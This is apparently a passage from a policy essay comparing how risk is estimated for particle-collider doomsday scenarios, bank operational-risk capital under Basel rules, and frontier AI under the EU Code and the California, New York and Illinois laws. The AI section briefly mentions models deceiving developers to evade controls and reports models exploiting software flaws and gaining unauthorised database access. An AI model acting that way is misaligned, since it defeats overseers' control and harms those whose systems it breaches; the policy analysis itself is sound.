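*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) explained why the Earth's own survival gives a false sense of security. Whether cosmic accidents destroy a typical planet every 10,000 years or never do, all observers will find that their own planet has survived, so its survival cannot favour either hypothesis. This observation-selection effect also weakens the evidence from the years that RHIC and the LHC have since run safely, because nobody would be here to record a catastrophe.

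Tegmark and Bostrom got around this problem by using objects whose destruction would have left observers alive. The other planets have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This method does not work for vacuum decay, a third feared disaster, in which a collision would tip empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them.

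For that case they used the Earth's age. If vacuum decay strikes a region at random about once every τ years, the chance that the region is intact at time t is

e^(−t/τ)

If τ were small, nearly all surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They put the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year, because natural collisions should trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would.

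Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* found an error in the first version of their paper. A planet's formation date is informative only if the catastrophe could also have struck before the planet existed, which is true of vacuum decay but not of a strangelet or an asteroid. The revised paper relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay, so its central idea still holds. Kent also noted that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 falls to 10, and that even 10⁻¹² is a thousand times his limit.

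### Black holes at the LHC

Physicists had dismissed the possibility of black holes at RHIC because gravity between particles is far too weak to make them. By 2008, work in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind that argument, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might make tiny black holes. Theorists expected these to evaporate almost instantly by Hawking radiation, but no experiment had detected that radiation.

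In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a study for CERN's management, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes of collisions on Earth. Even ignoring the selection effect, that record without a catastrophe only bounds the risk at about 1 in 33,000 per programme. In addition, any black holes made by cosmic rays would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while some made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay.

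Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave the most thorough answer in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They examined what would happen if black holes did not evaporate, contrary to Hawking's prediction. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge. The Earth and Sun would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and both have survived, so only neutral black holes could still be dangerous.

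For neutral black holes, the danger depends on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun's remaining lifetime. White dwarfs are dense enough to trap black holes made by cosmic rays, and if the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, these would have destroyed the stars in much less than the billion years or more that such stars have lasted. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

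This is better evidence than the RHIC reviewers had, because it does not depend on Hawking radiation and because observers would still exist if white dwarfs had been destroyed. A more powerful collider needs its own analysis, however. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) began one in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

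### When the argument may be wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why with a short piece of algebra. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so

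P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's estimate further would hardly change the total.

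A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect.

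The calculation is weakest at P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, for which Ord and colleagues gave only an illustrative value. A mistake in a paper about white dwarfs does not make a collider more likely to create black holes. Jaffe's group had likewise already noted that the assumptions that would invalidate their own bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

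| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Many physicists would find 0.15% absurdly high, since the disaster also requires extra dimensions, a failure of Hawking's theory and a way for black holes to lose their charge. They would probably be right, but that is a judgement about physics that somebody should write down and defend, and the safety reports did not quantify it.

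Using several independent arguments reduces the problem. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. But arguments, like emergency pumps, can fail from a shared cause. If 5% of flaws affect all three arguments, the chance rises to about 1 in 20,000. Kent warned that theory and astronomical evidence are not independent, because physicists need theory to interpret the evidence. For black holes, one such link strengthens the case for safety. An error that stopped them from evaporating would probably also stop them from shedding their charge, and the survival of the Earth and Sun is evidence against dangerous charged black holes.

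### Who decided

No safety regulator ruled on strangelets or black holes. Brookhaven's director and CERN's management chose the reviewers, and the laboratories went ahead on the reviewers' advice. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 group worked in its theory division, including Mangano, whose study the group relied on. Few outsiders could have done the calculations, but the physicists who did them had an interest in the machines and no special training in deciding what risks the public should bear. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first draft of Brookhaven's review, and he found no sign that the laboratory sought approval again after the reviewers revised it.

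Courts in the United States and Germany rejected challenges to the LHC without deciding whether the safety argument was correct. In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit to stop American participation, ruling that it lacked jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Germany's Constitutional Court also rejected a complaint in 2010.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

If nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, a decision-maker can ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. The worst result of running a collider is the loss of the Earth, and the worst result of leaving it off is apparently some lost knowledge, so under maximin the collider should stay off. Maximin is one way to formalise the precautionary principle, the idea that officials may act against a grave danger before they have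 proof.

The obvious objection to maximin is that it would block almost anything, because somebody can imagine a disastrous outcome for any action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry called Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can stop a project by describing a large enough disaster. The paper considers this worry irrelevant to AI, where forecasters' probabilities are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answered a similar complaint about their own method with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for that to destroy the world, so dropping the pencil and not dropping it seem equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Maximin can't be defended this way because it ignores how likely the outcomes are.

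Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, would therefore restrict maximin. He thinks it makes most sense when officials cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding that outcome neither costs too much nor creates grave dangers of its own. Colliders clearly meet the second condition. They meet the first only in part, because physicists could not defend a figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ but had good reasons to think the probability very low.

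The third depends on which precaution is chosen, since banning colliders would sacrifice a whole field of research, while a delay for further checks would sacrifice much less. Kent thought more theoretical work and a cautious programme of preliminary experiments could have considerably tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk. Ord and colleagues suggested having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger was real, with each criticising the other's work. Kent also wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone built the machine, and to involve experts with no stake in the result.

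## Bank losses: firms' own models of rare events, permitted and then withdrawn

A higher risk estimate can cost a bank hundreds of millions of euros, whereas a slightly higher one would have cost CERN's physicists nothing, even though they had an interest in their machine. Under Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, regulators let large banks use their own models to set the capital they held against rare disasters such as fraud. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. It is expensive, so banks usually want a lower requirement.

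Bankers use the term operational risk for the risk of losses from fraud, mistakes, failed computer systems, lawsuits and outside events such as fires, but not from unpaid loans or falling markets. Most operational losses are small and frequent, such as those from copied cards and mistyped payments, so a bank may have thousands on record but none large enough to ruin it. Much larger losses do occur. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing one trader's unauthorised positions.

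The agreement came from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose members write its standards into national law. The committee called the modelling option the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA). Its rules, reissued as *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), required a standard comparable to 99.9% confidence over one year, meaning that a bank's losses should exceed the modelled figure only once in a thousand years. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach.

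### Four inputs and no recipe

Because five years of data cannot show a thousand-year loss, the rules required three inputs besides the bank's own losses. Banks had to use other banks' losses, from public reports or shared databases. They had to ask managers and risk experts to describe plausible severe losses, much as insurers imagine terrorist attacks. They also had to consider indicators of their business and controls, such as changes in how well they checked their traders.

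The rules did not fix how much each input should count. A bank needed a "credible, transparent, well-documented and verifiable" way of weighting them, and could rely heavily on scenarios when few large losses had been recorded. Suppose other banks' records suggest that a bank of this size loses more than €10 million in a single event once in five years, and this bank has had no such loss in five years. Its analyst could defend treating the outside record as worth either ten years of the bank's own record or two. With ten, she has two losses in 15 years, or one every 7.5 years. With two, she has 0.4 losses in seven years, or one every 17.5 years.

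Most of the data on large losses came from scenarios. According to the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of guidelines for these models, many banks had about 20 times as many scenarios above €10 million as actual losses of that size. The frequencies that the scenarios implied were broadly consistent with the banks' own records. This gives some support to the estimates for losses of €10 million, but it is little evidence about losses of €1 billion.

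### A thousand-year loss from 50 losses

The standard model has two parts. A frequency distribution gives the number of losses in a year, N, and a severity distribution gives the size of each, X. The year's total is

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

A computer randomly draws the number of losses in a year, draws a size for each, and adds them up. It repeats this for perhaps a million simulated years. The 99.9% figure is the annual total that only one year in a thousand exceeds.

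When severity has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but not negligible, one enormous loss usually causes the worst years. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) gives a shortcut for that case. If a bank has λ losses a year on average, its 99.9% annual loss is roughly the single loss x for which

P(X > x) = 0.001/λ

For a bank with ten losses a year, that is the 99.99th percentile of severity, the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. Five years of data would contain about 50 losses. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) calls it impossible in practice to estimate the annual figure from observed losses alone. The bank has to fit a curve to the losses it has and extend the curve far beyond them.

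Suppose the bank records only losses above €100,000. One analyst fits a Pareto curve, on which the chance that a recorded loss exceeds €x is (x/100,000)^(−1.25). Another fits a log-normal curve, with a median of €74,000 and σ = 1.54, to the amount by which each loss exceeds €100,000.

| Share of losses below this size | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | €126,000 | €126,000 |
| 50% | €174,000 | €174,000 |
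| 75% | €309,000 | €303,000 |
| 90% | €631,000 | €631,000 |
| 95% | €1.03 million | €1.10 million |
| 99% | €2.7 million | €4.0 million |
| 99.99% | €23 million | €158 million |

The curves agree to within 7% up to the 95th percentile, and only two or three of the 50 losses should be larger than that. The data therefore cannot show which curve is right, but the Pareto curve gives a thousand-year loss seven times as large. (Allowing for the year's other losses adds about €3 million to one figure and €5 million to the other.)

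Even if a bank knew that its losses followed a Pareto curve, 50 losses would determine the curve's exponent only to between about 0.9 and 1.6, at 95% confidence. The thousand-year loss would be €2.7 billion with an exponent of 0.9 and €32 million with 1.6. Errors in the exponent also raise the average estimate across banks, a problem that *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) examines. The thousand-year loss here is the 99.99th percentile, which equals €100,000 × 10^(4k), where k is one divided by the exponent. If the true k is 0.8, that loss is €158 million. If half the banks estimate k as 0.7 and half as 0.9, their answers are €63 million and €398 million, which average €231 million.

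In its draft, the Basel Committee recognised that estimates of the rarest, largest losses could be highly unstable, and told banks to put a confidence interval around their results. It also wanted models to produce a "realistic" capital figure without caps or other corrections. But nobody has an observed once-in-a-thousand-years loss to compare the figure with, so a bank could judge whether it was realistic only against the capital it already expected to hold. This encouraged banks to choose whichever loss curve gave the capital figure they expected.

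### One more loss

Suppose the bank with 50 losses then suffers a loss of €10 million, which the Pareto curve predicts about once in 30 years. If the original losses matched each curve closely, refitting the Pareto curve to all 51 losses raises the thousand-year loss from €158 million to €321 million, an increase 16 times the size of the new loss. The log-normal estimate also rises, from €23 million to about €40 million.

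A large loss can reveal a danger that the model missed, so some increase in capital is reasonable, although the bank may be no riskier than it was the day before. In a draft, the Basel Committee told banks not to switch to a curve with a lighter tail after a large loss, because the loss was either a sign of higher risk or a rare accident, and neither justified less capital.

A bank could leave the approach with its supervisor's permission. According to Risk.net's *RBI reverts to standardised op risk modelling to smooth out charges*, the Austrian lender Raiffeisen Bank International dropped its model to make its capital less sensitive to money set aside for legal claims, including claims over foreign-currency mortgages in Poland. Stability is a legitimate aim, but a bank that can choose its method has an obvious reason to use its own model only while the model is favourable.

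### Who gains from a low estimate

A bank could lower its capital requirement without falsifying anything. It could choose the lighter of two curves that fitted equally well, give its own record of few large losses more weight than other banks' disasters, or argue that frauds and computer failures rarely strike in the same year. The rules dealt best with the last of these, because a bank had to add up the figures for its different types of loss unless it could justify a lower total to its supervisor. But even this safeguard often relied on opinion, since the Basel Committee reported that expert judgement was the main source for estimates of how losses were related.

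The typical bank using the AMA held operational risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, while the simplest alternative required 15%. AMA banks also had more losses above €100,000, even after allowing for their size. This raises the suspicion that their models underestimated risk, but the comparison cannot show how many of the estimates were too low. The Committee thought that better record-keeping and more complex business might explain some of the extra losses, and banks had an incentive to adopt the AMA only if it would lower their requirement.

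In 2019 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand revoked ANZ New Zealand's permission to use its own model for operational risk capital, because of failures in the bank's controls and in its directors' formal assurances that went back five years. The journalist Gareth Vaughan reported that the change raised ANZ's minimum operational risk capital by about 60%, to NZ$760 million. The permission had therefore lowered the bank's capital requirement by about NZ$285 million.

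As with the Shuttle's early flights, a bank whose estimate was too low would usually still have a clean record. By the zero-event bound, confirming that a bank's losses exceed its estimate only once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 bank-years with no such loss. The 42 AMA banks that the Basel Committee had surveyed would need about 71 years to accumulate that many, even if their losses were independent.

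Supervisors instead relied on inspecting the models and on a "use test", which required banks to use the same system in running their business. This is sensible because a bank that plans with its own estimate is harmed if the estimate is wrong. But the evidence is discouraging. In a survey of 53 banks by ORX (2016), an industry association that pools banks' loss data, only 32% thought the final capital figure improved their risk management. AI developers that assess their own models also have an interest in the answer, and a use test could work for them only if they based real decisions on the result.

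### A formula instead of a model

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), which let banks use their own models to calculate capital for operational risk. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* said that the AMA's complexity and the wide range of banks' methods had made capital figures hard to compare and weakened confidence in them. It did not accuse banks of choosing low estimates. GlobalCapital's opinion article *Just scrap operational risk* claimed instead that most banks' figures were similar, because each was "a pure guess, governed by a defined rule".

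ORX's figures fit the Committee's account better. In its sample of 54 banks, American banks typically held operational risk capital equal to 32% of their annual income, compared with 14% for European banks. Differences between models cannot explain the whole gap, because some of the banks did not use the AMA and the American banks were larger.

The final reforms of December 2017 replaced the models with a formula. It starts with a business indicator, a measure of the bank's income and activity averaged over three years. The bank holds 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. It multiplies the total, B, by

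ln(e − 1 + (15A/B)^0.8)

where A is its average annual operational loss over the past ten years. A bank with an indicator of €5 billion has a B of €720 million. If its losses average €48 million a year, the multiplier is exactly 1. A single loss of €96 million, or two average years' worth, would raise the requirement by about 6%, to €760 million. In the earlier example, a loss worth two average years doubled the Pareto estimate.

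The formula does not estimate a thousand-year loss, and a supervisor can check it with a calculator. But its percentages reflect a judgement about how much capital banks of each size should hold, and a bank that improves its controls doesn't benefit until its ten-year average loss falls.

### What the banks said they would lose

The Basel Committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, had said that opinions of the advanced measurement approach (AMA) largely converged, according to Risk.net's *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*. Practitioners were divided, and some called the proposal to scrap the AMA a "tantrum-like reaction" in *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani, 2016) found the proposed replacement formula unstable and insensitive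 to risk, and argued for keeping internal models but standardising how banks built them.

ORX showed one kind of instability in the formula by adding invented losses to real banks' records. The 2016 version gave extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million, so raising a loss from exactly one of these thresholds to one euro above it could change the loss-based part of the formula by up to 10%. The Committee removed the thresholds from the final version.

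The complaint that the formula is insensitive to risk is harder to answer. Staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), argued that it could not distinguish between banks with different risks and broke the link between managers' actions and capital requirements. They found that its results varied more from bank to bank than those of models fitted to loss data. ORX also found a wider spread relative to income in every region but one. But a wide spread is not necessarily a fault, since banks may differ in risk, and ORX admitted that nobody knows the true capital figure to compare the results with. With a common formula, an outsider can at least see why two banks' requirements differ.

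In ORX's survey, 87% of banks said that internal methods helped them manage operational risk, and they most often credited the scenarios and the records of losses. These banks stood to lose the option of using their own models, but their answers are still useful because they valued the preparation far more than the result. A regulator can require scenarios and good records without letting a bank set its own capital. The banks' best reply was that senior managers would care less about operational risk once the models no longer affected capital, which more than half of them expected. ORX also warned that banks might stop recording the causes of losses, because the new formula needed only the size and date of each one.

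### Where the reform stands

The final text let each country decide whether to count past losses, as ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* records. A country that ignores them fixes the multiplier at 1, so two banks of the same size hold the same capital even if one has lost billions to fraud. In Risk.net's *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*, Credit Suisse's Dimitris Bartzilas objected that this choice meant banks' figures were no longer directly comparable, although comparability had been the main reason for the reform.

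The AMA was due to be removed from the international rules at the end of 2022, after a delay announced early in the pandemic (Better Regulation's *OPE30 Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2020)). The European Union has applied the new formula since January 2025, without counting banks' past losses in it. British banks are preparing to start using it in January 2027. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority still expects banks to use scenario analysis for the extra capital it sets for each of them, according to Howden's *Pillar 2A under the spotlight*. Banks there will still have to imagine severe losses, but the regulator will decide how those scenarios affect their capital requirements.

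In the United States, the largest banks still had to use their own models in 2026. They calculate their total capital requirement with both their models and a standardised method, and must meet the stricter result, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. This limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate. Regulators proposed a replacement in 2023, met heavy criticism, and issued a new version on 19 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, the new version would end the double calculation and use a standard operational risk charge, partly to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of models.

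The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to put the proposal out for comment. Its staff estimated that the whole package would cut the largest banks' required capital by 4.8% (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026)). Critics quoted in American Banker's *Banks get operational risk relief in Basel proposal* warned that lower capital could make the financial system more fragile. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman* (2026)).

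## AI laws: estimates required, methods left open

Bank regulators told banks what standard their loss estimates had to meet and let them choose the method. The laws that now cover the most advanced AI models leave more to the companies. Developers must assess the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, but they choose their own methods and mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The European Union asks them to estimate a probability, which may be a word instead of a number. California, New York and Illinois ask for an assessment but don't specify its form, and they also ask for reports when something goes badly wrong.

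### What Europe's Code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the commitments on estimating risk:

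| Measure | What a developer commits to do |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Gather evidence from outside the model, for example from past incidents, forecasts or expert panels |
| 3.2 | Conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour |
| 3.3 | "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", building on written scenarios |
| 3.4 | "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk" |
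| 4.1 | Set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, and apply them "incorporating a safety margin" |
| 4.2 | "only proceed" if the risks are "determined to be acceptable" |

Under Measure 3.4, estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A developer may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. It may also write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or just call the risk "moderate".

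The phrase "state-of-the-art" ties the requirement to the best current practice, which is not yet very good. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that most published estimates measured only what models can do. A high score on a virology test is an input to a risk estimate, like the failure rate of a pump, but it does not show how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. Some researchers have since built numerical models of the whole path to harm, but the Code does not require developers to use them.

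Developers face a similar difficulty in setting the safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, safeguards that people bypass, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Benjamin and colleagues suggested a margin for new rockets by comparing earlier estimates with actual losses. AI developers have no comparable history, and the Code sets no minimum margin.

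One requirement in Measure 1.1 could begin to create that history. A developer that has divided a risk into tiers must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions. Anyone with access to these forecasts can check them within a few years, unlike a probability of catastrophe. They could serve the same purpose as Cooke's seed questions, but a firm can forecast its own progress more easily than an attack, and it runs many of the tests that determine whether a model has reached a tier.

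The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". It applies the principle only by saying that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. The EPA uses default values for some gaps in its data on chemicals, but the preamble provides none for a risk that nobody can estimate. Measure 7.2 is more demanding because a developer must report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for going ahead would no longer hold.

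### Three American laws with one definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same words.

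This definition gives exact figures for the damage but describes the probability only as "foreseeable" and "material". Two developers could both estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident each year and still disagree about whether the risk is material. The word "foreseeable" also excludes Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, accidents nobody has thought of.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. A false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal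 unless it was reasonable and made in good faith, so an estimate that turns out to be far too low may still be lawful.

None of the three laws sets a maximum risk. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
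|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

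*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law. The difference in how the two laws check developers matters more for the quality of the estimates. California's SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law firm Akerman finds that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

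Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The audit is a useful check on honesty and diligence, but an auditor could find that a company followed its framework perfectly even if the framework's thresholds were much too high, much as Boeing's MCAS software met a dangerous specification.

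### What the incident reports will count

The three laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident" with four categories. Three categories require actual harm: injury or death after somebody steals or alters a model, injury or death after loss of control, and damage from one of the catastrophic risks. Only the fourth covers a precursor to harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

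The theft of a model is therefore not reportable if no one is hurt. A model's break-in to another company's database probably isn't either, unless the model also deceived its developer. The NRC studies comparable near misses at reactors because they can be far more common than accidents. The state laws require developers to report accidents but few near misses, although near misses would provide most of the data. The EU Code does better because it requires developers to consider near misses when they identify risks.

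Analysts will also need to know how much the models were used to turn incident counts into rates. If California records 10 incidents in one year and 20 in the next, the models may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them twice as much. The laws require each report to include the date and a description of the incident, but not how many hours the model had run or how many people had used it.

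In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 about a year after it passed. They write that during that year models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, turning some hypothetical risks into documented ones. They support the law's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and the government verifies their claims. But they conclude that California still needs stronger organisations to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

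It is too early to judge how much evidence SB 53 has produced, because the law exempts individual incident reports from public-records requests and the state does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. Independent expertise may also be scarce. One of the study's authors has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

### Capabilities in place of risk

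Both the EU Code and the state laws rely on capability thresholds. A developer names something a model might be able to do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, and commits to stronger safeguards before any model can do it. Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires tiers that are measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and allows developers to add risk estimates.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capability thresholds are attractive because developers can test a capability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found that companies setting capability thresholds had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and had paid little attention to how likely that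 was.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model the paths to harm, and finally work out which capability would push the risk over the limit. Suppose a government will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a certain kind of attack, and each group attempting one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. If 20 groups try each year, AI can raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 200,000, a 50% increase, without exceeding the limit. If only two groups try, it can raise each group's chance by up to 1 in 20,000, which would make each six times as likely to succeed. The capability threshold therefore depends on the number of groups. A developer cannot learn that number by testing its model, and Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold most of what is known about attackers.

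Setting a limit in advance prevents a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. It also lets the company compare dangers, so that it doesn't accidentally tolerate a much higher risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. But a strict limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, as capital requirements did for banks. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate into stages and giving each to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any one of them to manipulate the total.

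Someone also has to choose the limit, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. They also ask what an AI model's risk should be compared with. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to that of competitors' models, every company may find its own contribution small while the total keeps growing. The American definition partly closes this loophole because it excludes information that people could get elsewhere only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model.

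Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or regulator, or run further tests, but capability thresholds would remain the main trigger for safeguards. The NRC treats its safety goals similarly, but it can also rely on detailed deterministic requirements, whereas an AI regulator would have to rely on capability thresholds that the companies wrote.

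### A tolerance that the regulator sets

Touzet and colleagues outline a framework that would give risk estimates more weight. Developers would model the paths to harm and estimate the probability and damage of each, independent experts would audit the work, and the regulator would compare the result with a tolerance it had set beforehand. That comparison would help determine whether the developer may release the model. The framework would fill two gaps in the American laws, because the regulator would decide what risk is acceptable instead of the developer, and the auditor would examine the estimate itself.

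The arrangement closely resembles the one that the Basel Committee abandoned for banks, and auditors of AI models would have even fewer past losses to work with. They could still catch the kinds of faults that reviewers found in the DHS laboratory assessments, such as an arithmetic error, a missing scenario or an assumption that failures are independent, but they could not show that an estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator may have to make its own estimates.

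Touzet and colleagues also want deterministic requirements for the gravest risks, and argue that the probability of some outcomes "must be zero". No industry in their survey achieves that. Airliners, for example, must be able to survive an engine failure during take-off, but they can still crash. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge a more basic obstacle: nobody can yet list the accidents an AI model must withstand, because its behaviour comes from training rather than design. Engineers can write such a list for a reactor because they know how its parts work. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

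### What "unlikely" means

Measure 3.4 allows estimates to be given in words, which makes them hard to compare. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, and his colleagues reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had all agreed on the wording, but when Kent later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Morgan's EPA advisers disagreed even more widely about what "likely" meant.

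Publishing a definition of a probability term does not ensure that readers will interpret it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people who read sentences from IPCC reports interpreted such terms as much closer to 50%, even when they could consult the definitions. Their interpretations improved when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the term.

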